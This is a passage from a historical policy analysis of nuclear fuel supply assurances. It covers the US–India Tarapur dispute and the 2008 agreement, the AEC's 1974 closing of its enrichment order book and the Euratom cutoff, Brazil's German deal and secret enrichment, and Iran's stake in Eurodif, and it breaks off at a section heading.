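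On the agreement alone, India had the better case. Under a long-established rule of international law, a state cannot excuse a failure to perform a treaty by pointing to its own legislation. The American complaint about India's other plants also matched none of the grounds for suspension in the 1963 text. But the rule did not help India inside the United States, where a later act of Congress prevails over an earlier agreement and the NRC had to apply the Act. The contract also gave the United States a serious answer to India's case, because the agreement provided that fuel would be delivered on the contract's terms. Nobody ever ruled on the question. When a member asked in 1981 whether India would go to the International Court of Justice, Rao said the government had no interest in going to any court.

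India had a practical reason not to declare a breach. As Desai told the Lok Sabha, the Americans had only delayed, not refused, and India could not buy fuel elsewhere unless they refused. If they did, India could turn to any supplier and reprocess the spent fuel as it liked. A licence that was always pending therefore held India to its promise of exclusivity and gave it little in return. Rao complained in 1981 that some delays were so long that they "almost amount to default", but the agreement did not define how late a delivery had to be to count as a default.

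Desai also admitted that the trouble had begun with India's own test, though he did not think it justified the American response. He told members that he would get a "copious supply" at once if he signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that he would close Tarapur rather than sign. By April 1981 the American negotiators had suggested an "amicable termination" of the agreement, while India was still asking them to carry it out on the pre-1978 terms.

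India's leverage came from its spent fuel. By 1980 it held about 200 tons of used American fuel, containing more than a ton of plutonium, and had made clear that it would consider itself free to reprocess this fuel if supply stopped. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor who testified to the Senate, called the position blackmail. Carter cited the risk of reprocessing as a reason to send more fuel. The last shipments were therefore probably approved more because of what India could do with the fuel it already had than because of the 1963 promise.

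### France, then China and Russia

In July 1982 the United States proposed that France take over as supplier and that the rest of the 1963 agreement remain unchanged. India accepted once both governments had confirmed those terms. The arrangement helped Washington because France had no law like the Act of 1978. India kept an agreement that Rao considered useful and avoided the consequences of breaking it.

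French officials then set a condition, which Rao described to the Rajya Sabha that October. They wanted some safeguards to continue after the agreement expired in 1993, and India would not agree. The United States had made the same demand. The French did not object to reprocessing, the subject of India's other old dispute with Washington. Several members of parliament distrusted the arrangement. Jaswant Singh pointed out that India had been trying for six to eight years to get French fuel for a reactor at Kalpakkam and had received none.

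India and the United States amended the 1963 agreement by an exchange of notes on 30 November 1982, listed in the United Nations' *Agreement for co-operation between the Government of the United States of America* and India. France then supplied the fuel for ten years, according to Business India (1993), and stopped when the agreement expired in October 1993. By then France also required comprehensive safeguards for new nuclear supply, as did the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting governments formed in response to India's 1974 test. Unlike the United States, France met its obligation to the end and then declined to take on another.

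India next turned to governments willing to sell without comprehensive safeguards. China, then outside the Suppliers Group, delivered fuel for Tarapur in 1995. Russia followed in 2001, over the objections of most other members of the group. Nuclear Engineering International has reported a more recent contract under which Russia's TVEL supplies several dozen tonnes of enriched uranium pellets.

India could change suppliers this often because it made its own fuel assemblies. The Russian pellets go to the factory at Hyderabad, as French uranium hexafluoride did earlier.

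### What India asked for in 2007

India and the United States agreed the text of a new 123 agreement in July 2007. It came into force on 6 December 2008, after Congress had changed the law and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had exempted India from its rule on comprehensive safeguards. India placed its civil reactors, but not its military plants, under permanent safeguards. The agreement's fuel clauses seem to cover the problems that had arisen at Tarapur.

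The United States agreed to support India's effort to build a strategic fuel reserve large enough to guard against disruption over the lifetime of its reactors. By contrast, India had accepted a limit on its fuel stocks in 1963. If supply failed despite the reserve, the two governments would convene a group of friendly suppliers, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore it. India was also to seek a fuel supply agreement with the IAEA, as well as a safeguards agreement allowing it to take "corrective measures" to keep its reactors running if foreign fuel stopped.

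These clauses are weak as legal obligations. The promise to support a reserve fixes no quantity, price or date, and convening a group of suppliers does not oblige any of them to sell. India got its corrective measures into the safeguards agreement, but only in the preamble and without a definition. They might mean using fuel from an unsafeguarded source, or taking a reactor out of safeguards, which the IAEA would probably dispute. When President George W. Bush sent the 123 agreement to Congress in September 2008, he described the fuel assurances as political commitments that the text did not make legally binding.

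American legislation also conflicts with the fuel assurances the United States gave India. The Hyde Act of 2006, which made the nuclear agreement between the two countries possible, set a policy that India's fuel reserve should match reasonable operating requirements, which is less than a lifetime's supply. The act also directed the United States, if it ended its own exports, to try to stop other suppliers from replacing them. An American government that followed this policy would be working against the group of friendly suppliers it had promised to convene.

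India also did not close the legal gap that had let the United States cut off fuel for Tarapur. Under the new agreement, each party carries out its obligations in accordance with its national laws and licence requirements. The 1963 agreement had no such clause for fuel, so India's legal position is in that respect worse than before. Defenders of the deal argue that another article, which requires both parties to act in good faith and in accordance with international law, prevents either from using a new domestic law as an excuse. The two articles conflict, and no arbitrator has the authority to decide which prevails. Either government can also end the agreement with a year's notice. Chellaney objected that the United States had kept its legal right to stop cooperation and had given India only a political assurance that it would reserve that right for extraordinary circumstances.

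The exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group has been worth more to India than the fuel clauses. It left each exporting government free to decide whether to supply India, and India signed nuclear cooperation agreements with France and Russia before the end of 2008. The French company Areva had delivered 300 tonnes of uranium by March 2012, the Congressional Research Service reports, while American companies had yet to begin nuclear trade with India. India can now replace a single supplier that changes its law, but it would be in much greater difficulty if it tested another weapon and all its suppliers stopped deliveries together.

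## Keeping commitments to allies when capacity or policy changes, as the United States did not in the 1970s

Other buyers could treat the Tarapur cutoff as a special case because India had tested a nuclear device and kept some of its plants closed to inspectors. But the United States also changed the terms of supply for allies such as West Germany and Japan, which had done neither. In 1974 it stopped taking new orders for enrichment. In 1978 it halted nuclear exports to the European Community for about three months because Euratom, the Community's nuclear organisation, refused to renegotiate an agreement due to run until 1995.

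### One large seller and three kinds of contract

In the early 1970s the United States was the only country selling enrichment abroad on a large scale. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned three plants, at Oak Ridge, Paducah and Portsmouth, which it had built to make weapons material. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, explained in 1975 that French and British plants could cover little more than domestic needs and that the Soviet Union had only begun to offer its services in the West. According to GAO, American cooperation agreements promised foreign buyers "equitable access" to the AEC's plants, and officials had told Congress and foreign governments that this meant first come, first served.

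In 1973 the AEC changed what a buyer had to commit to, and in 1978 its successor, the Department of Energy, partly reversed the change. Shea, who headed the NRC's international office, sent the NRC a comparison of the contracts in *Staff Meetings with Euratom and DOE Representatives* (1979).

| | Requirements contract, 1969–72 | Fixed-commitment contract, from 1973 | Adjustable contract, from 1978 |
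|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Whatever the reactor needs, up to a ceiling | Firm for ten years | Firm for five years, with some variation in the last two |
| Signing | About a year before first delivery | Eight years before | Six to ten years before |
| Price | Published price or contract ceiling, whichever is lower | Price in force at delivery | Price in force at delivery, up to a ceiling |
| Cancelling | Free with 3½ or 5 years' notice | Charge | Charge |

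The AEC wanted firm orders so that it could plan new plants around real demand instead of forecasts. Utilities now bore the cost of a wrong forecast. They also had to pay in advance, about $4 million for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, and lost the money if they cancelled, as William Voigt, the Energy Department's head of enrichment, explained in NRC's *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979). The AEC, however, could end the contract at no cost once a private American company offered the same service on reasonable terms.

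### Closing the order book

Utilities that needed their first fuel between July 1978 and June 1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign. In March the AEC's Brussels office reported little interest, because European utilities hoped to buy from the plants that Urenco and Eurodif were planning. At the end of May it still expected requests for only seven reactors, but a month later it had requests for 33. GAO could not fully explain the rush, but after the oil crisis France had enlarged its nuclear programme beyond what its share of Eurodif could fuel, and Urenco was behind schedule.

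The AEC estimated that its plants could supply reactors with a combined capacity of 290,000 megawatts, or 320,000 if it used more natural uranium for each unit of product. By the end of June it had signed contracts for 273,000 megawatts and had requests for another 91,000. Its rules barred it from selling more than it could produce, and on 9 June it had suspended signing. (Voigt later gave the total under contract that summer as 323,000 megawatts, a figure that included some conditional contracts.)

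If the AEC had kept to the order in which requests arrived, Western Europe would have received one firm contract and Japan 25. After consulting the State Department, the AEC moved six contracts away from Japan: two to France, two to West Germany, one to Spain and one to Puerto Rico's utility. Mexico also gained two because of an earlier American commitment through the IAEA. GAO's figures give this result:

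| | Requests | Firm contracts by order of arrival | Firm contracts in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, including Puerto Rico | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Japan | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Western Europe | 33 | 1 | 6 |
| Others | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 93 | 46 | 48 |

Japanese utilities had applied early, as the rule encouraged them to, and lost contracts to buyers who had applied late. While signing was suspended for everyone else, the AEC bypassed the queue and signed provisional contracts for one reactor in Egypt, one in Israel and two in Iran, because President Richard Nixon had promised them.

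On 6 August the AEC offered the remaining 45 applicants conditional contracts. These would take effect only if American regulators approved the use of recycled plutonium as reactor fuel by 30 June 1975, or by a later date that both sides accepted. Plutonium would replace some enriched uranium, and the AEC calculated that the saving would free enough enrichment capacity for 44,000 megawatts, exactly its shortfall. The AEC offered 27 of these contracts to Western Europe, eight to Japan, six to Iran, and two to Brazil for its planned Angra reactors.

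Three days before he left office, Nixon promised that the United States would meet the needs of customers with conditional contracts whether or not regulators approved the use of plutonium as reactor fuel. American embassies repeated the assurance, but nobody had decided where the fuel would come from. The AEC hoped that a private company would build a plant, and it had a stockpile that could fill the gap for a while. By the spring of 1975, Robert Seamans, who ran the agency that had taken over the enrichment plants, was telling the White House budget office that uncertainty over plutonium cast doubt on the conditional contracts. The approval never came, and some of the conditional customers dropped out.

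### Was the capacity really full?

The United States argued that the AEC had no choice. Ray (1974), who chaired the agency, told Congress in *Opening Statement* on 25 June that it had reached its legal limit. That limit protected every customer who had already signed, since the AEC could not sell the same capacity twice, and closing the order books took no fuel away from anyone with a firm contract. Ray added that uncommitted stocks, equivalent to 20 to 40 million SWU, would prevent a shortage while private companies built the next plants.

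The government's plants had a real capacity limit, but only contracted orders reached it. Ray suspected even then that utilities had overstated how soon they needed fuel, to secure what Ray called an "extraordinary and unique bargain". When Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner who had opposed a Tarapur shipment, questioned Voigt in 1979, Voigt agreed it had been clear that customers could not take the fuel as fast as they had contracted for it. In 1975 the government let customers postpone or cancel orders without charge, and by 1981 its plants were running at about 40 percent of capacity.

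In June 1974 the oil crisis had just pushed up every forecast of nuclear power, but the US government could still have met the expected demand by building another enrichment plant and selling its output in advance. It did not build one because Nixon had decided in 1971 that private industry should provide the next capacity, which would also keep billions of dollars out of the federal budget. No company made a firm commitment to build, and the government took no new orders for almost four years. Foreign utilities therefore lost access because of a domestic decision about who should own enrichment plants, as well as a shortage of capacity.

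### Reopening the Euratom agreement

Soon after the order book reopened, the 1978 Act that stopped Tarapur's fuel also affected Euratom. Euratom's cooperation agreements with the United States, concluded between 1958 and 1960, were unusual because they did not give Washington a right of prior consent over the reprocessing of all American-supplied fuel. The Act made that right a condition of export. It exempted Euratom until March 1980, provided that Euratom agreed within a month to renegotiate.

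Euratom refused, and the United States stopped its exports. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981) records a cutoff in April 1978, though many accounts describe it as only a threat. The cutoff ended in July, when Euratom agreed to "discuss" the agreements as long as the talks left out reprocessing until an international study of the fuel cycle was finished.

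In 1978 Gerard Smith, Carter's ambassador for non-proliferation, warned the President that Europeans resented American "duress" and thought a US domestic law was breaking an international obligation (*Letter From Ambassador-at-Large and Special Representative for Non-Proliferation Matters Smith*). India was making the same complaint. Smith also found the Europeans determined to depend on the United States as little as possible for nuclear energy. A veto over reprocessing would have let Washington decide how they used fuel they had already bought.

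When the exemption ran out, the President could extend it for only a year at a time, and Congress could block the extension. Carter announced the first extension in February 1980 in *Exports of Nuclear Fuels* (Carter, 1980), arguing that a halt would seriously damage American non-proliferation aims and that continued supply was essential to showing that the United States was a reliable partner. A second extension followed in 1981, although Euratom still denied that it was negotiating.

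Euratom kept its fuel supply without conceding anything on reprocessing, a much better result than India's. Its own enrichment plants were coming into operation, and it could buy from the Soviet Union. But its American supply now depended on a yearly decision in Washington, although the agreement had promised supply until 1995. GAO thought the annual decision might be an irritant that served no useful purpose. According to *Atomic rumblings*, a Reagan-era article in the magazine *Europe*, Euratom's members believed the United States was reneging on a binding agreement even as it granted the waivers.

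### How many customers left

Foreign customers probably ended seven American enrichment contracts between June 1978 and June 1979. Shea told the NRC in June 1979 that they had ended eight, but a table that Voigt's staff showed the commissioners two weeks later lists six German contracts, one Spanish contract and one for an American reactor.

Some of the seven buyers left for reasons other than distrust. Voigt wrote for the Department of Energy (1979) that in four cases the utilities had cancelled or delayed the reactor, though he later told the NRC that the Spanish order, one of the four, had gone to Eurodif. The other three contracts were for the German reactors Philippsburg-2, Biblis-A and Würgassen, whose owners still needed fuel and turned to a European supplier.

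The German owners of Philippsburg-2 sent representatives to Washington to explain that they were pleased with the quality, punctuality and price of American enrichment but doubted its "security of supply". By this they meant the export licence, since any one of the agencies involved could hold up the fuel. They considered a delay caused by political changes a breach of contract. They also had a grievance from the 1974 closing, because the AEC had no capacity left to sell them the extra enrichment when they enlarged the planned reactor from 864 to 1,253 megawatts.

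Euratom officials also told the Americans that the main factor in the cancellations was Europe's wish to use its own spare enrichment capacity, and Voigt accepted that the West German government had pressed utilities to buy from Urenco. Price does not explain the cancellations, since the Energy Department charged $88.65 per SWU, some $20 to $30 less than its European rivals.

The seven contracts were only about one in twenty of those held abroad. This share probably understates the distrust, because a utility with a fixed-commitment contract had to pay to leave and might stay with a supplier it no longer trusted. All three German reactors that changed supplier had old requirements contracts, which a utility could cancel for free with enough notice.

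GAO concluded in 1981 that it could not measure how many sales the United States had lost because of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, since foreign buyers rarely distinguished the Act from other American policies and the reactor market had shrunk. The American share of reactor capacity exported to the non-communist world had already fallen before the Act, from 86 percent in 1970–73 to 45 percent in 1974–77. GAO traced doubts about American enrichment to a series of decisions: offering a less attractive contract, closing the order book in 1974, issuing export licences late, pressing other countries to put off using plutonium, and tightening export controls. West German officials still called the closing of the order book capricious.

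### What drove Urenco and Eurodif

Both European enrichment companies, Urenco (founded in March 1970) and Eurodif (1972), predate the events that supposedly prompted their creation. *Enrichment Supply and Technology Outside the United States* (Levin and Blumkin, 1977), a survey drawn from press reports, found that most countries interested in enrichment mainly wanted an assured supply of fuel, while a few hoped to profit from their uranium ore or cheap electricity.

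The desire for independence predated the American suspension of 1974 and was strengthened by the Arab oil embargo of 1973. There were also commercial motives. *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar 2019) describes French and West German nuclear industries that needed foreign customers because they could not sell enough at home. Between the late 1960s and the late 1970s, France's share of reactor exports to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 to 18 percent, and West Germany's from 7.5 to 20 percent. Sarkar judges that the 1974 suspension gave both countries "additional impetus" to develop and sell fuel technology.

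Eurodif began building its plant in July 1974, too soon for the American suspension of new enrichment orders in June to have been the cause. It later raised the planned capacity from 9 to 10.8 million SWU a year, and in 1975 its members set up a sister company to study a second plant. The suspension also brought the Europeans customers. By the end of 1976 Eurodif had sold 10 million SWU to Japan for delivery in the 1980s, and Urenco had sold 2 million to Brazil. The Soviet Union had sold 23.5 million SWU to nine Western European countries, five of which were members of Urenco or Eurodif. Europe would very likely have had its own enrichment without the American decisions, but Eurodif and Urenco would have found it harder to win orders if the United States, a cheaper supplier, had still been taking them.

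### Signs that buyers could have read

The AEC had given almost a year's public notice. In July 1973 its officials told Congress that they would reach their contracting limit between the spring and autumn of 1974. In May the agency had announced that customers must sign contracts eight years before delivery, up from one year. A seller that asks for such long commitments and money in advance probably expects a shortage or wants someone else to carry the risk of a surplus. Japanese utilities applied early and did far better than the Europeans, even after losing six contracts.

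Late licences caused problems before any reactor ran short of fuel, which a buyer watching only its electricity output would miss. In March 1979 Jan Mennicken, the head of Euratom's supply agency, told NRC staff that late licences had not yet seriously endangered reactor operation but were already disrupting conversion and fabrication, raising costs and causing layoffs. American officials also kept asking for new information, such as written assurances on physical security.

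Voigt wanted to reassure customers with a five-year export licence that matched the five firm years of the new contract. Shea replied that the NRC could not promise licences far in advance. A utility would therefore have to commit six to ten years before delivery, long before it knew whether the fuel could leave the United States.

Some buyers began to demand terms that protected them against unreliable supplier governments. When South Korea ordered four reactors from the American company Westinghouse, it insisted on a right to cancel if the export licences came late. Taiwan had bought all six of its reactors from American companies, but in 1980 it invited international bids for two more. It required each bidder's government, within four months of the bid, to commit to issuing the licences for the reactor and its fuel and to guarantee enrichment for the plant's forty-year life. American manufacturers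 doubted that their government could meet these terms.

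## Relying on a second supplier, as Brazil did with West Germany

A recipient state that doubts one supplier can turn to another. Brazil did so in 1975, when it signed an agreement with West Germany for up to eight reactors and the plants to fuel them. But West Germany was an American ally and shared its best enrichment technology with Britain and the Netherlands, so Brazil had to worry about decisions by those three governments as well as by the United States.

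### Angra 1 and the reactors planned after it

Brazil's military government ordered the country's first power reactor, Angra 1, from the American company Westinghouse in 1971. According to *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency* (Patti and Spektor, 2020), which draws on American and Brazilian archives, Westinghouse would hand over a finished plant and Brazil would buy the fuel from the AEC under multiyear contracts. Brazil also wanted help with enrichment and reprocessing, but the United States left both out of the deal. Brazil had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it accepted IAEA inspection of this reactor.

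When the AEC stopped taking orders in 1974, Brazil's next two reactors got only conditional contracts. The cause was probably the AEC's limited capacity, which also affected Japan and Western Europe. The Angra 1 agreement probably still held, since the American embassy expected in 1975 that Brazil would buy American fuel for the reactor (U.S. State Department, *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State*). Dunlap (2017), in *Parallel Power Play*, a history of the Brazilian and Argentine programmes, instead attributes the stop to India's nuclear test and considers that it left the agreement "functionally void".

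The contracts Brazil had signed two months earlier allowed for such a disruption, but the Brazilian government still took great offence, pointing out that Israel and Egypt had kept their contracts. In November 1974 a visiting American delegation replied that future supply would depend partly on recipients' attitudes to the use of the fuel. Brazil had first heard that the AEC lacked capacity, and now heard that its own nuclear policy mattered too, so it could reasonably conclude that a new American enrichment plant alone would not secure its supply.

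### What West Germany sold

The two governments signed their agreement in Bonn, the West German capital, on 27 June 1975. It provided for:

- up to eight reactors of about 1,300 megawatts each by 1990, starting with Angra 2 and Angra 3

- joint companies to look for uranium and to make fuel and reactor parts in Brazil

- an enrichment plant using a German process called the jet nozzle

- a pilot plant for reprocessing spent fuel

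- training for Brazilian engineers

Bandarra (2021), in *From Bonn with love*, puts the deal's value at about 12 billion marks, the largest single export in German history. Besides orders for its reactor industry, West Germany wanted uranium. The journalist Gall explained at the time, in *Atoms for Brazil, dangers for all* (1976), that West Germany had no uranium of its own and hoped its geologists would find some in Brazil.

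In a jet nozzle plant, uranium hexafluoride mixed with a light gas flows at high speed around a tightly curved wall. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and a blade splits the stream in two. The method avoids the centrifuge's fast-spinning rotor, but pumping the gas takes a great deal of electricity. By 1975 it had worked only in a pilot plant. Gall reported that Nuclebrás, Brazil's new state nuclear company, would pay to develop it to industrial scale.

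Brazil had wanted centrifuges. Patti and Spektor found that the West German government decided in May 1974 not to export them but did not tell the Brazilians at once, and that the talks advanced quickly from June to October. One likely reason for the silence was commercial, since the news might have ended the negotiations. Another was West Germany's agreement with its Urenco partners to keep centrifuge technology secret. Brazil had hoped to protect itself from a fuel cutoff, but it got the jet nozzle process, which nobody had used commercially and which never produced reactor fuel on an industrial scale in Brazil.

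The safeguards went further than the IAEA normally required, covering every plant built with German help and any later plant that used German know-how. But Brazil kept inspectors out of anything it developed by itself.

### Pressure on Bonn, and a dispute in the Netherlands

In March 1975 the United States asked West Germany to delay the enrichment and reprocessing exports to Brazil until the main suppliers had agreed on common rules. The German ambassador answered that his government had obtained the best terms it could from Brazil, according to *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State*. American officials then proposed conditions in case the sale went ahead, including joint ownership of the sensitive plants and limiting enrichment to low levels, according to *Telegram 69772 From the Department of State*.

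The Germans had decided to keep centrifuges out of the deal about three months before American officials learned of the talks, according to the dates Patti and Spektor give, although they credit American pressure with the exclusion. They also cite William Gray, a historian of the German-American dispute, who found that Secretary of State Henry Kissinger kept the sale off the agenda in meetings with Chancellor Helmut Schmidt. The American effort before the signing was therefore weaker than it appears from the cables.

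American opposition to the deal became much stronger under President Jimmy Carter. In January 1977 Vice President Walter Mondale told the West Germans that the United States was "unalterably opposed" to nuclear transfers to Brazil. He asked them to suspend the agreement for review, according to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute. They refused and promised Brazil that they would guarantee its fuel. Sarkar found that Washington had few inducements to offer them. West Germany kept its word, but Brazilian officials had heard rumours for months that it would not.

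West Germany could not guarantee the fuel on its own. Brazil had ordered enrichment for its German reactors from Urenco, whose exports needed the consent of the West German, British and Dutch governments. Brazil had spread its purchases over more suppliers, but any one of these governments could block the fuel for the new reactors. By late 1976 a Dutch campaign was trying to cancel the deliveries, and Dutch politicians worried about the plutonium that Brazil could later separate from the spent fuel.

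The dispute never left a German-designed reactor without fuel, because Brazil ran short of money and did not connect Angra 2 to the grid until 2000. Urenco has since done most of Brazil's enrichment, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Brazil*. The second supplier proved fairly reliable in the long run, but nobody could have known that in the late 1970s, when Brazil had to decide whether to enrich uranium itself.

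Meanwhile the United States, Brazil's first supplier, withheld fuel from Angra 1 because Brazil refused the comprehensive safeguards that the 1978 Act required. Unlike the stop of 1974, this affected a reactor that Brazil had already bought. The loss of electricity was probably small, since Angra 1 joined the grid only in 1982 and had faults in its steam system. The reactor produced just 25 percent of its potential output over its first fifteen years.

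### A supply assurance that Brazil nearly accepted

In November 1976, after the German agreement but before the 1978 Act, President Gerald Ford's administration offered Brazil economic aid and nuclear fuel if it gave up the sensitive parts of the German deal. This would in effect have reversed the 1974 decision. Brazilian officials answered that they could not cancel the agreement outright but might accept a moratorium.

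In December an American lawyer, Seymour Rubin, flew to Brasília as a private emissary of both President Ford and President-elect Carter. He proposed that Brazil stop buying enrichment and reprocessing technology in return for an American commitment to supply reactors and fuel. President Ernesto Geisel agreed to further talks if they stayed secret. Inflation was 45 percent, and Geisel had reason to fear military hardliners if the talks became known.

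The talks collapsed within weeks. Joseph Nye, the new administration's non-proliferation official, told reporters off the record that the United States was trying to stop the German transfers in exchange for guaranteed fuel. Mondale then pressed the Germans without involving Brazil. Finally, the State Department announced that Brazil had agreed to renegotiate, although Brazil had not officially done so. Brazil withdrew from the talks in mid-February.

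The two sides never drafted the fuel guarantee, so nobody knows whether Brazil would have found it strong enough. Geisel might have been able to sign a finished agreement, but he could not risk being seen considering one. A supplier that wants a state to give up enrichment may therefore need to keep the offer confidential until it has settled the terms.

### The navy's centrifuges

According to Patti and Spektor, Brazil decided within a year of the failed talks to enrich uranium secretly, outside all safeguards. Officials had raised the idea earlier. In November 1976, they worried that Carter would force the Germans to retreat and considered speeding up national enrichment, if possible with help from German experts who had taken Brazilian citizenship.

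Brazil's navy developed centrifuges and wanted enriched uranium to power submarines. In September 1987 José Sarney, the first civilian president after the military regime, announced that Brazil had enriched uranium.

By then Brazil and Argentina were moving from rivalry to cooperation. Brazil's 1988 constitution limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. In 1991 Brazil signed an accord with Argentina that led to a joint inspection agency, ABACC, through which each country's experts inspect the other's plants. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a safeguards agreement between the two countries, ABACC and the IAEA came into force in March 1994. Under these agreements Brazil kept its enrichment technology but gave up the secrecy around it.

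Sources still disagree about how close the secret programme came to weapons work. Nuclear Engineering International calls it a nuclear weapons programme. Dunlap argues that neither country seriously tried to build a bomb, but also says that both ended "early-stage weapons development programs". Many of the Brazilian military's records remain closed.

### What Resende supplies

In 2000 the government commissioned the navy to build a commercial enrichment plant at Resende for the state fuel company INB. The first part opened in 2006. The navy makes the centrifuges and leases them to INB, which added the tenth cascade, or linked group of centrifuges, in November 2022. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Tenth centrifuge cascade is added at the Resende plant* (2022) gives an estimated capacity of 50,000 SWU a year.

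Enrichment at Resende covers about 70 percent of the fuel Angra 1 needs each year, the World Nuclear Association reported in October 2026. Angra 2 is twice as large. If it needs twice as much fuel, Resende can supply a little under a quarter of the enrichment for the two reactors together.

INB plans more than 30 further cascades. It expects to meet the needs of Angra 1 and 2 by 2033 and those of the unfinished Angra 3 by 2037, according to World Nuclear News' *INB and Amazul sign contract for next Resende phase*. Earlier forecasts were too optimistic. Nuclear Engineering International reported an initial plan for the first phase to supply 60 percent of those two reactors' needs by 2012.

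Resende is also expensive. The whole plant should cost about $730 million for roughly 200,000 SWU a year, or $3,650 per SWU of annual capacity, compared with an estimated $1,500 for Urenco's expansion. On the same financing terms, Resende's capital cost alone comes to about $370 per SWU produced, nearly twice the mid-2026 spot price.

The extra money has not made Brazil independent. It has no commercial plant to convert uranium into hexafluoride, so it has sent most of its uranium abroad for that step, mainly to France. In February 2025 INB hired a Russian company, Internexco, to convert and enrich 275 tonnes of Brazilian uranium concentrate. Brazil has large deposits but mined only 43 tonnes of uranium in 2022, the year it ordered 330 tonnes from Russia's Rosatom for delivery by 2027. Even if every planned centrifuge were running, a supplier government could still disrupt Brazil's fuel supply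 at the conversion stage.

### Did the supply setbacks cause the programme?

By one account, the United States drove Brazil to enrich uranium. The State Department's top science official told Congress that the 1974 cutback had triggered the German deal. Westinghouse believed it had more or less secured Brazil's next orders until the fuel contracts stopped, though Gall doubted this. In *A política estadunidense de não proliferação nuclear e o governo Geisel*, the Brazilian historian Perosa Junior traces the secret programme to Washington's shift from leniency to confrontation, which the military regime saw as interference.

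The rival account is that the fuel dispute gave Brazil's rulers a good argument for something they already wanted. They had been trying to get the technology for two decades:

- In 1953 Brazil secretly ordered three centrifuges in Germany. American officials seized them before they could be shipped.

- In 1967 the military government committed itself to keeping open the option of a nuclear explosive. The same year President Artur da Costa e Silva approved a report calling for independence in nuclear fuel "in the shortest time".

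- In the late 1960s West German officials offered a secret centrifuge plant. Brazil declined after the United States threatened to block a World Bank loan for hydroelectric dams, according to Brazil's chief nuclear negotiator.

The archives also show that Gall had the order of events wrong. He thought that intensive talks with the Germans began only after the American cutoff, but Patti and Spektor found them under way in mid-February 1974, months earlier. The American embassy knew in 1975 that the first steps had come before the dispute over conditional contracts. It could not tell how far officials who already favoured the Germans had exaggerated American "unreliability", the U.S. State Department cable shows. (Brazil may partly have been acting on an expected shortage, since the AEC had given early notice of its capacity limit.)

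The navy's aim of fuelling a submarine is the strongest evidence that the programme did not depend on the setbacks. Suppliers sold fuel on condition that the buyer used it peacefully, so no assurance for Angra could have covered a submarine. In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, Cleary (2012) similarly concluded from four cases, including Brazil's, that underlying interests usually influenced decisions about fuel-making more than American diplomacy did.

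The setbacks still influenced Brazil's decision to pursue enrichment in secret. Brazil had first looked for the technology abroad, and it accepted inspections as a condition of getting the German version. It turned to a secret programme of its own after it had failed to get centrifuges, the United States had pressed West Germany to withdraw, and the fuel offer had collapsed. A dependable fuel guarantee in 1974 would probably not have ended the military's interest in enrichment, but it would have deprived the military of its best public argument and might have persuaded Geisel to postpone the programme or keep it under inspection.

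### Argentina and South Africa

Argentina had tried to avoid the problem by choosing power reactors that ran on natural uranium. It still needed enriched uranium for research reactors, including those it hoped to export, and the 1978 Act cut off its American supply. That year it secretly began an enrichment project, with a plant at Pilcaniyeu in Patagonia, and it announced the project in 1983. Dunlap accepts that the Act indirectly pushed Argentina towards its own technology, but sees technological independence as the country's goal throughout. A plan for 1975 to 1985 had already called for a complete fuel industry before both the Act and the military coup of 1976. As in Brazil, the loss of fuel seems to have affected the timing of the program more than its goals.

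South Africa's enrichment program clearly predated the loss of its American fuel supply. The government announced its own process in 1970, several years before the United States stopped fuel for South Africa's Safari research reactor and refused to supply the power reactors at Koeberg. The cutoff gave South Africa a civilian reason to enrich, but the government also used its pilot plant to make uranium for weapons and built six bombs, which it later dismantled. Its process closely resembled the jet nozzle process that West Germany sold to Brazil, and Gall mentions reports of secret German help. West German officials had defended the sale to Brazil by arguing that the jet nozzle could hardly produce uranium for weapons.

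## Offering a share in a foreign plant, as France did to Iran through Eurodif

Unlike Brazil, which bought enrichment abroad as a customer, Iran tried to secure its supply by becoming part-owner of a foreign plant. In the mid-1970s it lent France $1 billion and acquired a tenth of Eurodif, the company building an enrichment plant at Tricastin in southern France. Iran never received any uranium from the plant. Iran was the first to cancel, in 1979, and France refused to deliver only about a decade later, but Iranian officials have cited Eurodif ever since as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable.

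### How Iran came to own a tenth

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands joined the first talks on Eurodif but left to develop centrifuges through Urenco, according to a French Senate report of 1980–81. France preferred gaseous diffusion, an older process that pushes uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers. Sweden also withdrew, and in 1974 it sold its 10 percent share to Iran, according to *An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* (Nephew and Clawson, 2025).

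Iran held its share indirectly, through a French-Iranian company called Sofidif. Iran owned 40 percent of Sofidif, and the French Atomic Energy Commission owned the other 60 percent. Sofidif owned 25 percent of Eurodif, so Iran's share of Eurodif was 10 percent. In 1977 France also held 28 percent of Eurodif directly, Italy held 25 percent, and Belgium and Spain held 11 percent each, according to the survey by Levin and Blumkin that Barzashka quotes in *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*.

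This arrangement favoured France. As majority owner of Sofidif, France could decide how Sofidif voted, unless the two partners had agreed otherwise. Together with its own 28 percent stake, this gave France 53 percent of the votes in Eurodif, although its financial interest was only 43 percent.

*Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*, a 1989 judgment of the French Court of Cassation, sets out the main financial terms. Under agreements of 23 February 1975, Iran lent the $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, and the French state guaranteed repayment. Iran's share entitled it to a tenth of the enriched uranium, which it still had to pay for. In 1977 it paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

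A tenth of Eurodif's planned capacity was about 1.1 million SWU a year, enough for eight 1,000-megawatt reactors. Iran had four under contract, two from West Germany and two from France. Iran also took 20 percent of Coredif, the company studying a second plant.

### What a shareholder could control

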